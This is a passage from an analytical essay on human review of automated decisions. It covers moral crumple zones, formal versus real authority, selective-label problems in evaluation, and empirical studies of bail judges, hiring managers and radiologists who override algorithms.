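An automated system gives a person little protection from blame if the people responsible for the system will not share it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for cases in which the nearest human takes the blame for the failure of a system that they barely controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the reputation of those responsible for it.

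Suppose the insurer gives a clerk 40 seconds to approve each of the machine's proposals. If she approves a wrongful refusal, her name is on the letter, although someone else set the pace and chose the software. Actual cases can be less clear-cut. *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025) describes a Tesla in "full self-driving" mode that killed a motorcyclist in April 2024. The driver had a duty to supervise the car but admitted looking at a phone, and faced arrest for vehicular homicide. Bonderud argues that Tesla may bear some responsibility too, because its software failed to detect the motorcyclist.

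People with no real choice also feel less responsible. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to watch ten short videos of a delivery drone that got into difficulty. They had up to seven seconds to choose a way to save it. Depending on the group, software offered all six possible actions or greyed out all but four, two or one. The researchers rigged the last flight so that every action led to a crash.

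Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than everyone else, while having two, four or six to choose from made no significant difference. Those with one action could also reject it, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions, perhaps because doing nothing could not save the drone. Although they felt least responsible, they made the most accurate decisions, because the software offered them only the best action.

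These participants faced no real consequences, and the experiment measured how responsible they felt, not how much others would blame them. A clerk whose only practical option is to confirm may feel little responsibility for a refusal and still lose her job over it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the burden of overseeing AI agents currently falls almost entirely on users. Guidelines and on-screen messages tell users to audit and double-check the output, but users have almost none of the tools they would need to do this well. A clerk who declines to sign under those conditions is being prudent, even if she thinks the machine is excellent.

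People who want a human to decide often quote a slide, attributed to IBM in 1979, which says that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must "never make a management decision". The slide's origin is uncertain. Bonderud quotes it on IBM's website and credits an "IBM Training Manual, 1979", but gives no image, title or page number. IBM is therefore willing to repeat the line, but the citation doesn't establish that anyone there wrote it in 1979.

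The argument should be judged on its merits, whoever wrote it. Its premise is correct, because an insurer can't dismiss or fine a fraud model. Kolt (2026), applying the law and economics of agency to AI agents, argues that the usual ways of controlling someone who acts on another's behalf (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may not work when an agent's decisions are hard to interpret and it operates at great speed and scale.

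But the conclusion follows only if no one except the decision-maker can answer for a decision. A claims director who chose the machine, set its threshold for refusing claims and can switch it off is better placed to answer for its mistakes than a clerk with 40 seconds per claim. So the slide gives good reason to name an owner before delegating, but little reason to require a signature on every case. The owner should be one person. Bonderud quotes the consultant Guy Pearce's warning that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability".

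### Formal and real authority

The clerk with 40 seconds has the right to decide, but she may have little influence on what happens. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole called the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over the decision *real authority*, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In their model, a boss has formal authority over the choice of a project and a subordinate can propose one. The boss finds out which project is best with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. A boss who knows the answer chooses for herself. One who doesn't will approve an informed subordinate's proposal, as long as their interests are similar enough for this to beat choosing blindly. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

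(1 − *E*) × *e*.

The machine can take the subordinate's place. It has a proposal for every claim, so *e* is close to 1. If the clerk investigates one claim in five thoroughly enough to form her own opinion, she really decides 2,000 of the 10,000 claims and the machine decides the other 8,000, even though she signs them all.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss also faces a trade-off. If she often overrules her subordinate, he has less reason to investigate, so she may do better to give him the formal authority as well. When the subordinate is a machine, the human is the one likely to become discouraged. Overruling a fraud model doesn't reduce the work it does, but a clerk who rarely finds anything to change in its decisions has less and less reason to check them.

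The management scholar Nicolai Foss applied this distinction to AI agents in an essay of November 2026. Heil (2026), in *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*, quotes the essay and describes a similar problem at a workshop on Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. The users checked that an answer had sources but not whether the sources were up to date, and the sources were outdated. Heil argues that the AI had framed the answer and the users checked it only within that frame.

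Written explanations may not reveal who had real authority. The analysts in Anthropic's trial mostly followed the agent's preference, but according to Heil, only 15% mentioned the AI when they explained their choices. An auditor who read their explanations would have concluded that they had decided on their own.

Incentives can leave even a well-informed reviewer without real authority. Safahi (2026), in *A Human in the Loop Is Not in Charge*, recalls reviewers in the payments industry who could formally stop a transaction. Their managers measured them on how many cases they cleared, every stop brought a complaint, and nobody thanked them when a stop proved right. This is one practitioner's recollection, but any manager can check for the same pattern. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, argues that a reviewer needs both permission and the practical power to act on an independent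 judgement in the time available. Without them, a human in the loop can hide that the organisation has already delegated the decision.

### What companies hand over

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. Faisal (2026) explains in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the interviews were anonymous and that the researchers chose the companies for variety, not to represent the economy. All the companies were Anthropic customers, so the sample excludes those that had decided against using AI.

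These companies often had AI produce the work and people check it. Law firms let AI draft some documents, then had junior and senior lawyers review them together so that the juniors could still learn to judge drafts, according to 虎嗅's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. A Czech account, AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), identifies the people who have to check the output as the bottleneck.

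Some companies built automated tools that worked and then shelved them, according to *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. The reasons included staff opposition, an uneven division of the remaining work and a lack of supporting arrangements. One law firm went back to its old process.

The staff had reasons to object. 虎嗅 reports that among the uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, while only 7% directly benefited employees. Two-thirds of the companies had reduced hiring because of AI, although only two had eliminated jobs and laid people off. One executive discovered that employees were hiding the ten hours a week that AI saved them because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. People with the same worries may therefore resist a machine openly or use it secretly, and a manager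 who looks only at the official process will misread both groups.

Companies also hold back changes to the software that runs their business. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports two surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% said they already let some changes go live after automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August the figure was 56%. The figures combine practice with plans, and such a large fall in one month may partly reflect who answered, so they are weak evidence that companies have taken decisions back from machines.

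### Whose interests the human serves

An incentive to keep a human can serve the organisation, the employee or both. Two hypothetical questions help show which. If the office guaranteed every clerk's job and pay, would it still want a clerk to approve each claim? If nobody could find out who had approved a claim, would the clerk still want to approve it?

An organisation can have its own reasons for keeping people in the loop, which would remain even if every job were guaranteed. An insurer may need someone to explain a refusal to a claimant, and a law firm may have juniors review drafts so that it will have competent seniors in ten years. Customers may also value a human decision enough to leave a company that stops offering one. The organisation can compare the value of these benefits with the cost of the clerks' time.

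Overriding the machine to look skilled fails both tests. It makes the insurer's decisions less accurate, and the clerk would have no reason to do it if her job were safe or nobody were watching. The same goes for a head of claims who opposes delegation because a smaller department would mean a smaller salary. Neither is being irrational or dishonest, and the organisation created the incentive. If it keeps all the gains from automation while staff risk losing their jobs, it should expect them to defend the old process.

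Some arrangements serve the organisation at the expense of everyone else. An insurer may keep a clerk in the loop mainly so that it can blame her when something goes wrong. The clerk then bears a risk she can't control, and the claimant gets a review in name only. The insurer can check for this by looking at what it did after its last few serious mistakes. If it disciplined the clerk each time but never changed the machine, the threshold or the time allowed per claim, she is there to take the blame.

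The office can also test for the reputational motive. It could promise that for six months nobody's overrides will count for or against them in appraisals or decisions about jobs, and see whether clerks override less. Staff have to believe the promise, so it should come from someone with the power to keep it. If overrides fall sharply, clerks were probably making many of them for the sake of their reputations. If overrides hardly change, the clerks may distrust the promise or the machine, or they may have information about the claims that the machine lacks.

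## Comparing people and the machine on the same cases

Suppose the insurer keeps its promise that overrides won't affect anyone's job, and the clerks still want to approve every claim. They may be right to want this. To find out, the insurer has to compare the clerks' decisions with the machine's on the same claims, or on groups of claims that differ only by chance.

### The record so far

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The formulas did as well as the clinicians or better in all but one. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33–47%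 of the studies and clinicians in 6–16%. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* found that formulas did better in 64 studies, about as well in 64 and worse in 8.

These studies compared two ways of combining facts, not of gathering them. An insurer could still send an assessor to inspect a flooded kitchen, then use a formula to draw a conclusion from her findings.

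A formula is usually cheaper than a clinician, so it is often the better choice even when the two are equally accurate. The manager has good reason to expect the machine to do at least as well as people, but in business forecasting the two are more evenly matched. In *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, Feddersen (2024) describes a study of five companies in which experts and statistical models were about equally accurate, and the combined forecasts were more accurate than either alone. In another study, experienced warehouse planners were as accurate as the statistical models on products with steady demand and more accurate on products with highly variable demand. Insurance claims could resemble either kind of product, so the office needs to run its own test.

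### Why consistency helps

A formula gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts, and people don't. Suppose a clerk's principles for judging claims would give the wrong answer 6% of the time. On a random 4% of claims, tiredness or a distraction makes her do the opposite of what those principles imply. She is wrong when she follows a bad answer or departs from a good one:

0.06 × 0.96 + 0.94 × 0.04 ≈ 9.5%.

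A machine that copied her principles and knew nothing else would be wrong on only 6%.

In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that even a crude rule can predict better than people do. He put a few relevant facts on a common scale and added them up with equal weights, rather than fitting the weights to data. In one of his examples, people's forecasts of students' grades had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades (1 would be perfect), while the equal-weights rule reached 0.60. A formula fitted to the people's forecasts, rather than to the grades, reached 0.50. It was more accurate than the people because it left out their inconsistency.

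A formula that avoids a judge's inconsistency can also miss things the judge knows. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, separates three things that shape a judge's prediction: recorded facts, relevant facts missing from the record (such as a gang tattoo), and noise such as fatigue. A formula that uses only the record excludes both the noise and the unrecorded facts. It predicts better than the judge only if the noise hurt the judge's predictions more than the unrecorded facts helped them.

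### The applicants nobody lent to

Many organisations can't look up whether people or the machine were right, because their own past decisions determined which outcomes they saw. This is the problem of *selective labels*. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting it as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. The repayment records showed whether a borrower had defaulted when the loan officers had approved a loan that the machine would have refused, but there were no such records for loans that the officers had refused and the machine would have approved.

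Imagine that a lender has 1,000 past applications and that its officers and its machine would each approve 700 of them.

| | Machine would approve | Machine would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Officers approved | 600 applicants, 30 defaulted | 100 applicants, 20 defaulted |
| Officers refused | 100 applicants, outcome unknown | 200 applicants, outcome unknown |

The officers' loans produced 50 defaults, or 7.1%. The machine's loans would have produced 30 defaults plus an unknown number among the 100 people whom only the machine would approve. Its default rate could be anywhere from 4.3% to 18.6%, and would be lower than the officers' only if fewer than 20 of those 100 people defaulted. The 200 applicants whom both refuse don't affect the comparison.

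The 100 refused applicants might have defaulted at a different rate from approved applicants who look similar on paper. An officer may have refused someone who could not explain what the loan was for, for example, without recording that in the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this case formally. When the decision-maker has seen more than the record contains, the data may support only a range of answers. A single figure requires assuming, roughly, that among people with the same recorded facts, those who were refused would have turned out like those who were approved.

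Leaving out the refused applicants is no better. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that tests of credit algorithms on approved applicants systematically misrepresented the algorithms' accuracy and fairness for all applicants. Retraining on approved cases can also make a model worse. In a simple example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), everyone the model accepts has a good outcome, so the data never include a failure or missed opportunity that would correct the model. The setting that best fits those cases is therefore the most extreme one the model allows.

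Whether a claim was fraudulent doesn't depend on the insurer's decision, so the insurer can still investigate claims it refused. The lender can't do the same because a loan it didn't make has no repayment history. The insurer can draw a random sample of past claims, both paid and refused, and ask experienced investigators to determine which were fraudulent without telling them what the clerk or the machine decided.

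Some claims will remain unclear even then. Doctors who predict recovery from brain injury have a similar problem, because treatment decisions determine whether anyone can observe a patient's recovery. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) scores the certain cases in the usual way and the rest against experts' guesses about what would have happened. An office that does this should report the two scores separately, because a good score on the unclear cases shows only that the machine agrees with the experts.

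### Recovering the missing outcomes

A lender can learn about some refused applicants by assigning applications to its officers at random. Suppose one officer approves 90% of her applicants and another approves 70%. Because assignment is random, the two groups of applicants should be alike. An analyst can take the lenient officer's approvals, whose outcomes are all known, and remove the ones the machine rates as riskiest until 70% of her applicants remain. If the remaining loans have a lower default rate than the strict officer's, the machine is better than the strict officer at picking out bad risks. The method gives no information about people whom even the lenient officer refused.

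For a fair comparison, the machine and the officers must both approve 70% of applicants. A machine that approved only the safest half would have fewer defaults than almost any officer, but that would show only that it was stricter.

An analyst can sometimes still get an answer when the approval rates differ. D'Amour discusses a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for trials that randomly assign which cases are decided with a machine's advice. Suppose that, for every 1,000 applicants, officers without advice approve 700, of whom 50 default, while officers with advice approve 750, of whom 55 default. Advice leads to 50 more loans, of which 5 default and 45 are repaid. Because random assignment makes the groups alike, this means that officers with advice turn away 45 fewer good applicants. The advice is worth having if a default costs less than nine times as much as refusing a good customer.

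This works because people made the decisions in both groups and the lender saw what followed. It assumes that the outcome depends only on whether the applicant got the loan, not on who or what decided. For a machine deciding alone, the same trial gives only a range of possible results, although D'Amour explains that combining data from both groups can give a narrower range than using either group's data alone.

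The most direct remedy is to approve a small random share of the people the office would otherwise refuse. The lender can focus on those whom only the machine would approve. If it lends to 100 of them at random and 12 default, the true default rate is probably between about 6% and 20%, so the machine is very likely better than the officers, whose disputed loans defaulted 20% of the time. The lender loses money on the 12 bad loans but earns interest on the 88 good ones. A small lender can afford that, and an insurer could do the same with modest claims, but no court would release a random sample of the defendants it considers dangerous.

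### Bail in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used several of these ideas to compare an algorithm with New York City judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Bail decisions suit this comparison because the law there required judges to consider only what a defendant might do if released. A sentencing judge would also have to consider punishment and deterrence, which a prediction of crime leaves out.

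The researchers trained an algorithm on the records of released defendants to predict "crime", which in their main analysis meant failing to appear in court. The courts had in effect assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others, so the lenient judges' releases showed how some of the people jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how much riskier these defendants might be than their records suggested.

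In these simulations, ranking defendants by the algorithm's prediction could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. A court could not achieve both maximum reductions at once. The gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that the judges were too ready to release high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor, and too harsh on low-risk defendants facing a serious charge. The additional people whom strict judges jailed came from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just from the next most dangerous group. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, much as Dawes would have expected.

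No defendant in this study was released on the algorithm's advice, and the results are only as reliable as the assumptions about people who stayed in jail. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Replacing judges' decisions where they made those mistakes improved outcomes, but whether replacing all their decisions did so depended on how one weighed jail against crime. These findings support delegating some decisions more strongly than delegating all of them.

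The result also depends on the machine. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared judges with the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points-based score that many American courts use, and found that the score made more errors than the judges and was too harsh. An insurer therefore can't cite the New York result as evidence for a fraud model it has bought. These comparisons also don't show whether a particular judge's overrides add knowledge, which Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined separately.

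### What spoils a comparison

The recorded outcome may not be the one the office cares about. Courts care about crime, but their data contain arrests and convictions. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* uses convictions, because wrongful arrests and police suspicion can distort arrest records. It therefore counts crimes that never led to a conviction as good behaviour. An insurer makes a worse version of this mistake if it treats "refused for suspected fraud" as proof of fraud, because the clerks would then be right by definition and the machine would score perfectly by copying them.

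Clerks may also have had a goal that the scoring doesn't measure. If they paid some doubtful £80 claims because investigating each one would have cost £300, a test that counts those payments as errors will underrate the clerks.

Giving clerks only the summary that the machine receives can make them look worse than they are, because they lose what they would have learned from a phone call, or better, because they avoid the clutter that misleads them. In the laboratory studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, amateurs sometimes predicted reoffending as well as an algorithm, but they did markedly worse in studies that didn't tell them after each case whether they were right. Clerks should therefore work on test claims as they do on ordinary ones, with the full file, the usual time limit and no instant feedback. The machine, too, should get only the information it would have on the day of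 the decision, which excludes an investigator's note written a month later.

An average error rate can hide the errors that matter most. If one claim in twenty is fraudulent, a machine that pays every claim is wrong 5% of the time, the same rate that the insurer's manager is pleased with. Suppose that in 10,000 claims the clerks wrongly refuse 100 and wrongly pay 400, while the machine wrongly refuses 300 and wrongly pays 100. The machine has the lower error rate, 4% against 5%. But if a wrongful refusal is nine times as bad as a wrongful payment, and each wrongful payment counts as one point, the clerks' errors total 1,300 points and the machine's total 2,800. The office should count the two kinds of error separately and apply weights it chose before seeing the results.

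### How many cases it takes

Small tests mostly produce luck. Suppose the machine is really wrong on 5% of claims and the clerks on 7%, and the office gives each a separate random group. By convention, a test should have at most a 5% chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). The number of claims needed in each group is then

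*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) / (0.07 − 0.05)² ≈ 2,200.

The two constants come from the 5% significance level and the 80% power. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the error rates, so small gaps take many more claims to detect. Telling 5% from 6% takes about 8,200 claims in each group, while telling 5% from 10% takes only about 430. If a sceptical clerk proposes a test on 500 claims, that is enough to expose a bad machine but too few to tell a good one from a slightly better one.

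Having the clerks and the machine decide the same claims saves work, because only the claims that exactly one of them gets wrong help show which is more accurate. If both are wrong on the same 3% of claims, the comparison needs about 1,200 claims in total instead of 4,400.

The claims must also be independent. Three hundred claims from one storm may all depend on the same question about flood cover, and a machine that answers it wrongly will get every claim wrong. As evidence, they are closer to one case than to 300, so the office should sample across months, regions and types of claim.

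### When the machine changes

By the time investigators have worked through 2,200 claims, the vendor may have replaced the machine, and with AI models the change can be large. METR, an organisation that evaluates these models, measures the length of software task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this length had been doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A comparison that staff won last year may therefore badly understate what a current model can do.

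Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the figure rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

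An insurer can't assume from any of this that its error rate on claims will fall. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and the gains are fastest where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Deciding whether a claimant is lying may be closer to those messier tasks than to writing code that a test can check. A conventional fraud model also doesn't improve unless someone retrains it.

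Each new version needs its own test on the office's claims, even if the vendor calls it a minor update, because a model can improve on average and still get worse at judging flood damage. Most of the cost of the first test goes to establishing which claims were honest. If the insurer saves those claims and their answers, and keeps them from anyone who trains the machine, it can test the next version on them in an afternoon. It should add recent claims each time, since the kinds of fraud may change from one winter to the next.

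## Testing whether human overrides add knowledge

Even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than the clerks overall, a clerk may have information about a particular claim that the machine lacks. Feddersen recounts the standard example from Paul Meehl, whose 1954 review found that formulas usually matched or beat clinicians. A statistical model predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg can predict better, however accurate the model usually is, because the model has no information about the leg.

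Many people who want to keep a human in the loop rely on this argument. A clerk may know that a burst main flooded the claimant's street last night, or that the missing receipt is in another file. The reply is that people also see broken legs where there are none. They give far too much weight to a nervous voice on the phone or to a similar past claim that turned out to be fraudulent.

People who had more information than a formula have often predicted no better. In most of the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl collected, the clinicians had all the facts that went into the formula and more, yet they did better than the formula in only eight. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after reading interview notes, personality and interest tests and an eight-page personal record, and then meeting each student. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the student's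 high school record did about as well for women and better for men. But the counsellors had to predict every student's grades, so the study doesn't show how they would have done if they had corrected only a few of the equation's predictions, as a clerk does when reviewing a machine's proposals.

### When an override reduces errors

Suppose that a wrongful refusal and a wrongful payment cost the same. If a clerk overrides *n* decisions and the machine was wrong in a share *q* of them, she adds *n*(1 − *q*) errors and removes *nq*, so the total changes by

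*n*(1 − *q*) − *nq* = *n*(1 − 2*q*).

This is negative only if *q* is more than one half, so overrides reduce errors only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases that people override.

The insurer's machine is wrong on 5% of all claims. The clerk's overrides reduce errors only if the machine is wrong on more than half of the claims she overrides, which is more than ten times its average error rate.

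The same rule shows how strong her evidence has to be. Before she opens a file, the odds are 19 to 1 that the machine is right. By Bayes' rule, a fact justifies an override only if it is more than 19 times as likely to turn up when the machine is wrong as when it is right. Few hunches meet that standard. If a clerk feels uneasy about 60% of the claims the machine gets wrong and only 10% of those it gets right, she has a talent for spotting errors. But in a year of 10,000 claims, she will feel uneasy about 300 wrong decisions and 950 right ones. If she reverses them all, the office's errors will rise from 500 to 1,150.

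A second clerk overrides only when she finds a document that the machine never received. She finds such a document in 50 of the 500 claims the machine gets wrong and in 10 of those it gets right, so her overrides reduce the errors from 500 to 460. She misses most of the machine's mistakes but still does more good than her colleague. The uneasy clerk could do better than either of them does now if she called the claimant when she felt uneasy, instead of overriding the machine. She feels uneasy about 1,250 of the 10,000 claims. The machine is wrong on 24% of those, and a call might settle many of them.

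If one kind of error is worse than the other, the chance of machine error that justifies an override is no longer one half. When a wrongful refusal is nine times as bad as a wrongful payment, a clerk should change a refusal to a payment if the chance that the machine is wrong exceeds 10%, but change a payment to a refusal only if that chance exceeds 90%. Even to meet the 10% condition, the clerk needs information the machine lacks, because a machine with accurate probabilities and the right threshold will refuse only claims that are more than 90% likely to be fraudulent.

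### Judges who overrode an algorithm

The most thorough test of overrides so far comes from bail hearings. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm gave each defendant points for factors such as age and previous arrests, then recommended release or detention. The judges could override it for any reason. They overrode 18% of its recommendations overall, 12% when it recommended release and 54% when it recommended detention.

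The law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. They usually decided before the hearing, from a written report. The report included facts that the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address, a detailed description of the charge and any warnings from the court's pretrial staff. So the researchers could see most of what each judge knew.

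A judge may override an algorithm because she thinks it has misjudged the defendant, or because she is stricter than the people who set its threshold. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they compared the misconduct rate among those defendants with the rate there would have been if she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who was only stricter would still rank defendants as the algorithm did, so the two rates would be equal. If her rate was higher, her overrides had made the decisions less accurate.

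Because of selective labels, the researchers could not look up what the detained defendants would have done. But they could estimate it, because the court had assigned cases to judges almost at random. For defendants below a given risk score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released. They drew a straight line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate what the misconduct rate would be if the algorithm released everyone below that score. They repeated this for a range of scores.

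On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. The 70% estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for the 90% estimate.

Of the defendants who were released, 15.9% committed misconduct. The estimated rate if everybody had been released is 14.7%, which implies that the jailed defendants were, on average, less likely to commit misconduct than those the judges let out. Some were in jail because they could not pay the bail a judge had set, so judges may have failed partly by misjudging what defendants could afford.

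Pursuing a different goal, such as preventing violent crime while tolerating missed court dates, doesn't seem to explain why most judges did worse than the algorithm. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its harm to society, 91% of judges still did worse. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes. The algorithm wasn't unusually hard to beat either, since it was a simple points system. A more sophisticated algorithm that the researchers built would have done better than 95% of the judges.

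The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm, and not just by luck. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and used the earlier half to predict the judge's misconduct rate in the later one. When they predicted a rate one point above the algorithm's, the actual rate was, on average, 0.69 points above it.

### What the better judges noticed

Angelova and colleagues classed judges as low-skill if they were very likely to be worse than the algorithm, and the rest as high-skill. Relative to the algorithm, the high-skill group lowered misconduct by an average of 1.5 percentage points, while the low-skill group raised it by 3.5.

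The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and treated the recorded facts in much the same way. Years of experience, a law degree and political affiliation didn't predict skill. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but no other characteristic made a significant difference.

The researchers then trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The high-skill judges did better than their model, so whatever else influenced their decisions was useful. The low-skill judges did worse than their model because the other influences on their decisions were mostly noise.

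Some of that noise came from the report. Compared with high-skill judges, low-skill judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact did much to predict risk. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult and people about whom the pretrial staff had raised warnings, although both facts did predict misconduct. In a survey, low-skill judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while high-skill judges put more on mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford. High-skill judges were also more likely to attach conditions such as drug treatment or supervision to a release, while low-skill judges relied more on money bail.

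Low-skill judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After they heard the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. A different judge had usually released that person, and the case provided almost no information about the next defendant. High-skill judges' release rate hardly changed after such cases.

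These explanations are less certain than the main result because the estimates for individual judges are noisy and the high-skill group probably contains some judges who are no better than the algorithm. The researchers call this part of their evidence suggestive. Even so, an insurer that wanted to let only its best clerks override the machine would have to score their decisions, because it could not identify the best clerks by seniority or by how rarely they override.

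### Hiring against the test

An office can learn something about overrides even without scoring each one. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for applicants to simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. The companies encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they liked. The companies worried most about turnover, because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, and new workers spent several weeks of that time in paid training. Introducing the test increased the average time workers stayed by about 25%.

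Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. Among 445 managers, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with workers staying 6–7% less time in the job, even when the researchers compared managers at the same location. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something good about the applicant, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers.

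The data did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases where every green applicant had turned the job down. But the pattern held when the researchers looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as hires. They also compared workers hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants from the same pool whom the company hired in a later month. Compared with the reds hired ahead of them, greens stayed 14% longer and yellows 12% longer. Greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be chance. The applicants hired later may have been better than most of those passed over, since a manager eventually chose them.

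At the six companies that recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably faster workers. This suggests that they were not accepting shorter service in exchange for faster work.

Hoffman and colleagues compared managers with one another, so the result doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. Managers who made few exceptions may have had good reasons for them. The jobs were also simple, and managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from a bad choice. The paper cites other research in which human judgement added something the numbers didn't capture, including reviews of scientific proposals and appraisals of staff in a highly skilled profession.

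### Overrides with another purpose

A person may also override a prediction even when he believes it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied judges who received risk scores to help with sentencing. The judges changed their sentences in response, but they also departed from the recommendations systematically, in ways that suggested they had other objectives. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

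The 2019 version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* reports that one reason judges departed from the algorithm's recommendations was youth. They systematically showed leniency to young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. Many of these decisions would count as errors if they were scored only as predictions of crime. But a sentencing judge, unlike a bail judge, may consider more than risk, and may think that a 19-year-old deserves a lighter sentence than a 40-year-old who is equally likely to reoffend.

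A clerk who pays a doubtful claim because the claimant is 84 and has no heating does something similar. She disagrees with the office's threshold, and later evidence that the claim was fraudulent would not prove her wrong. The insurer should decide whether it wants a more generous policy for such claimants. If it does, it can apply the policy to all of them, including those whose files go to a less sympathetic clerk.

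### Good information, badly combined

Some people have useful private information and still fail to improve on the machine. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays. The radiologists sometimes saw only the image and sometimes also received an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history or both. The history included test results and the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray, none of which the AI had. The researchers scored the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

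The clinical history made the radiologists more accurate, so they had valuable information that the AI lacked. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their performance on average. Their answers moved towards its predictions, so they weren't ignoring it. They became more accurate when the AI was very confident and less accurate when it was unsure.

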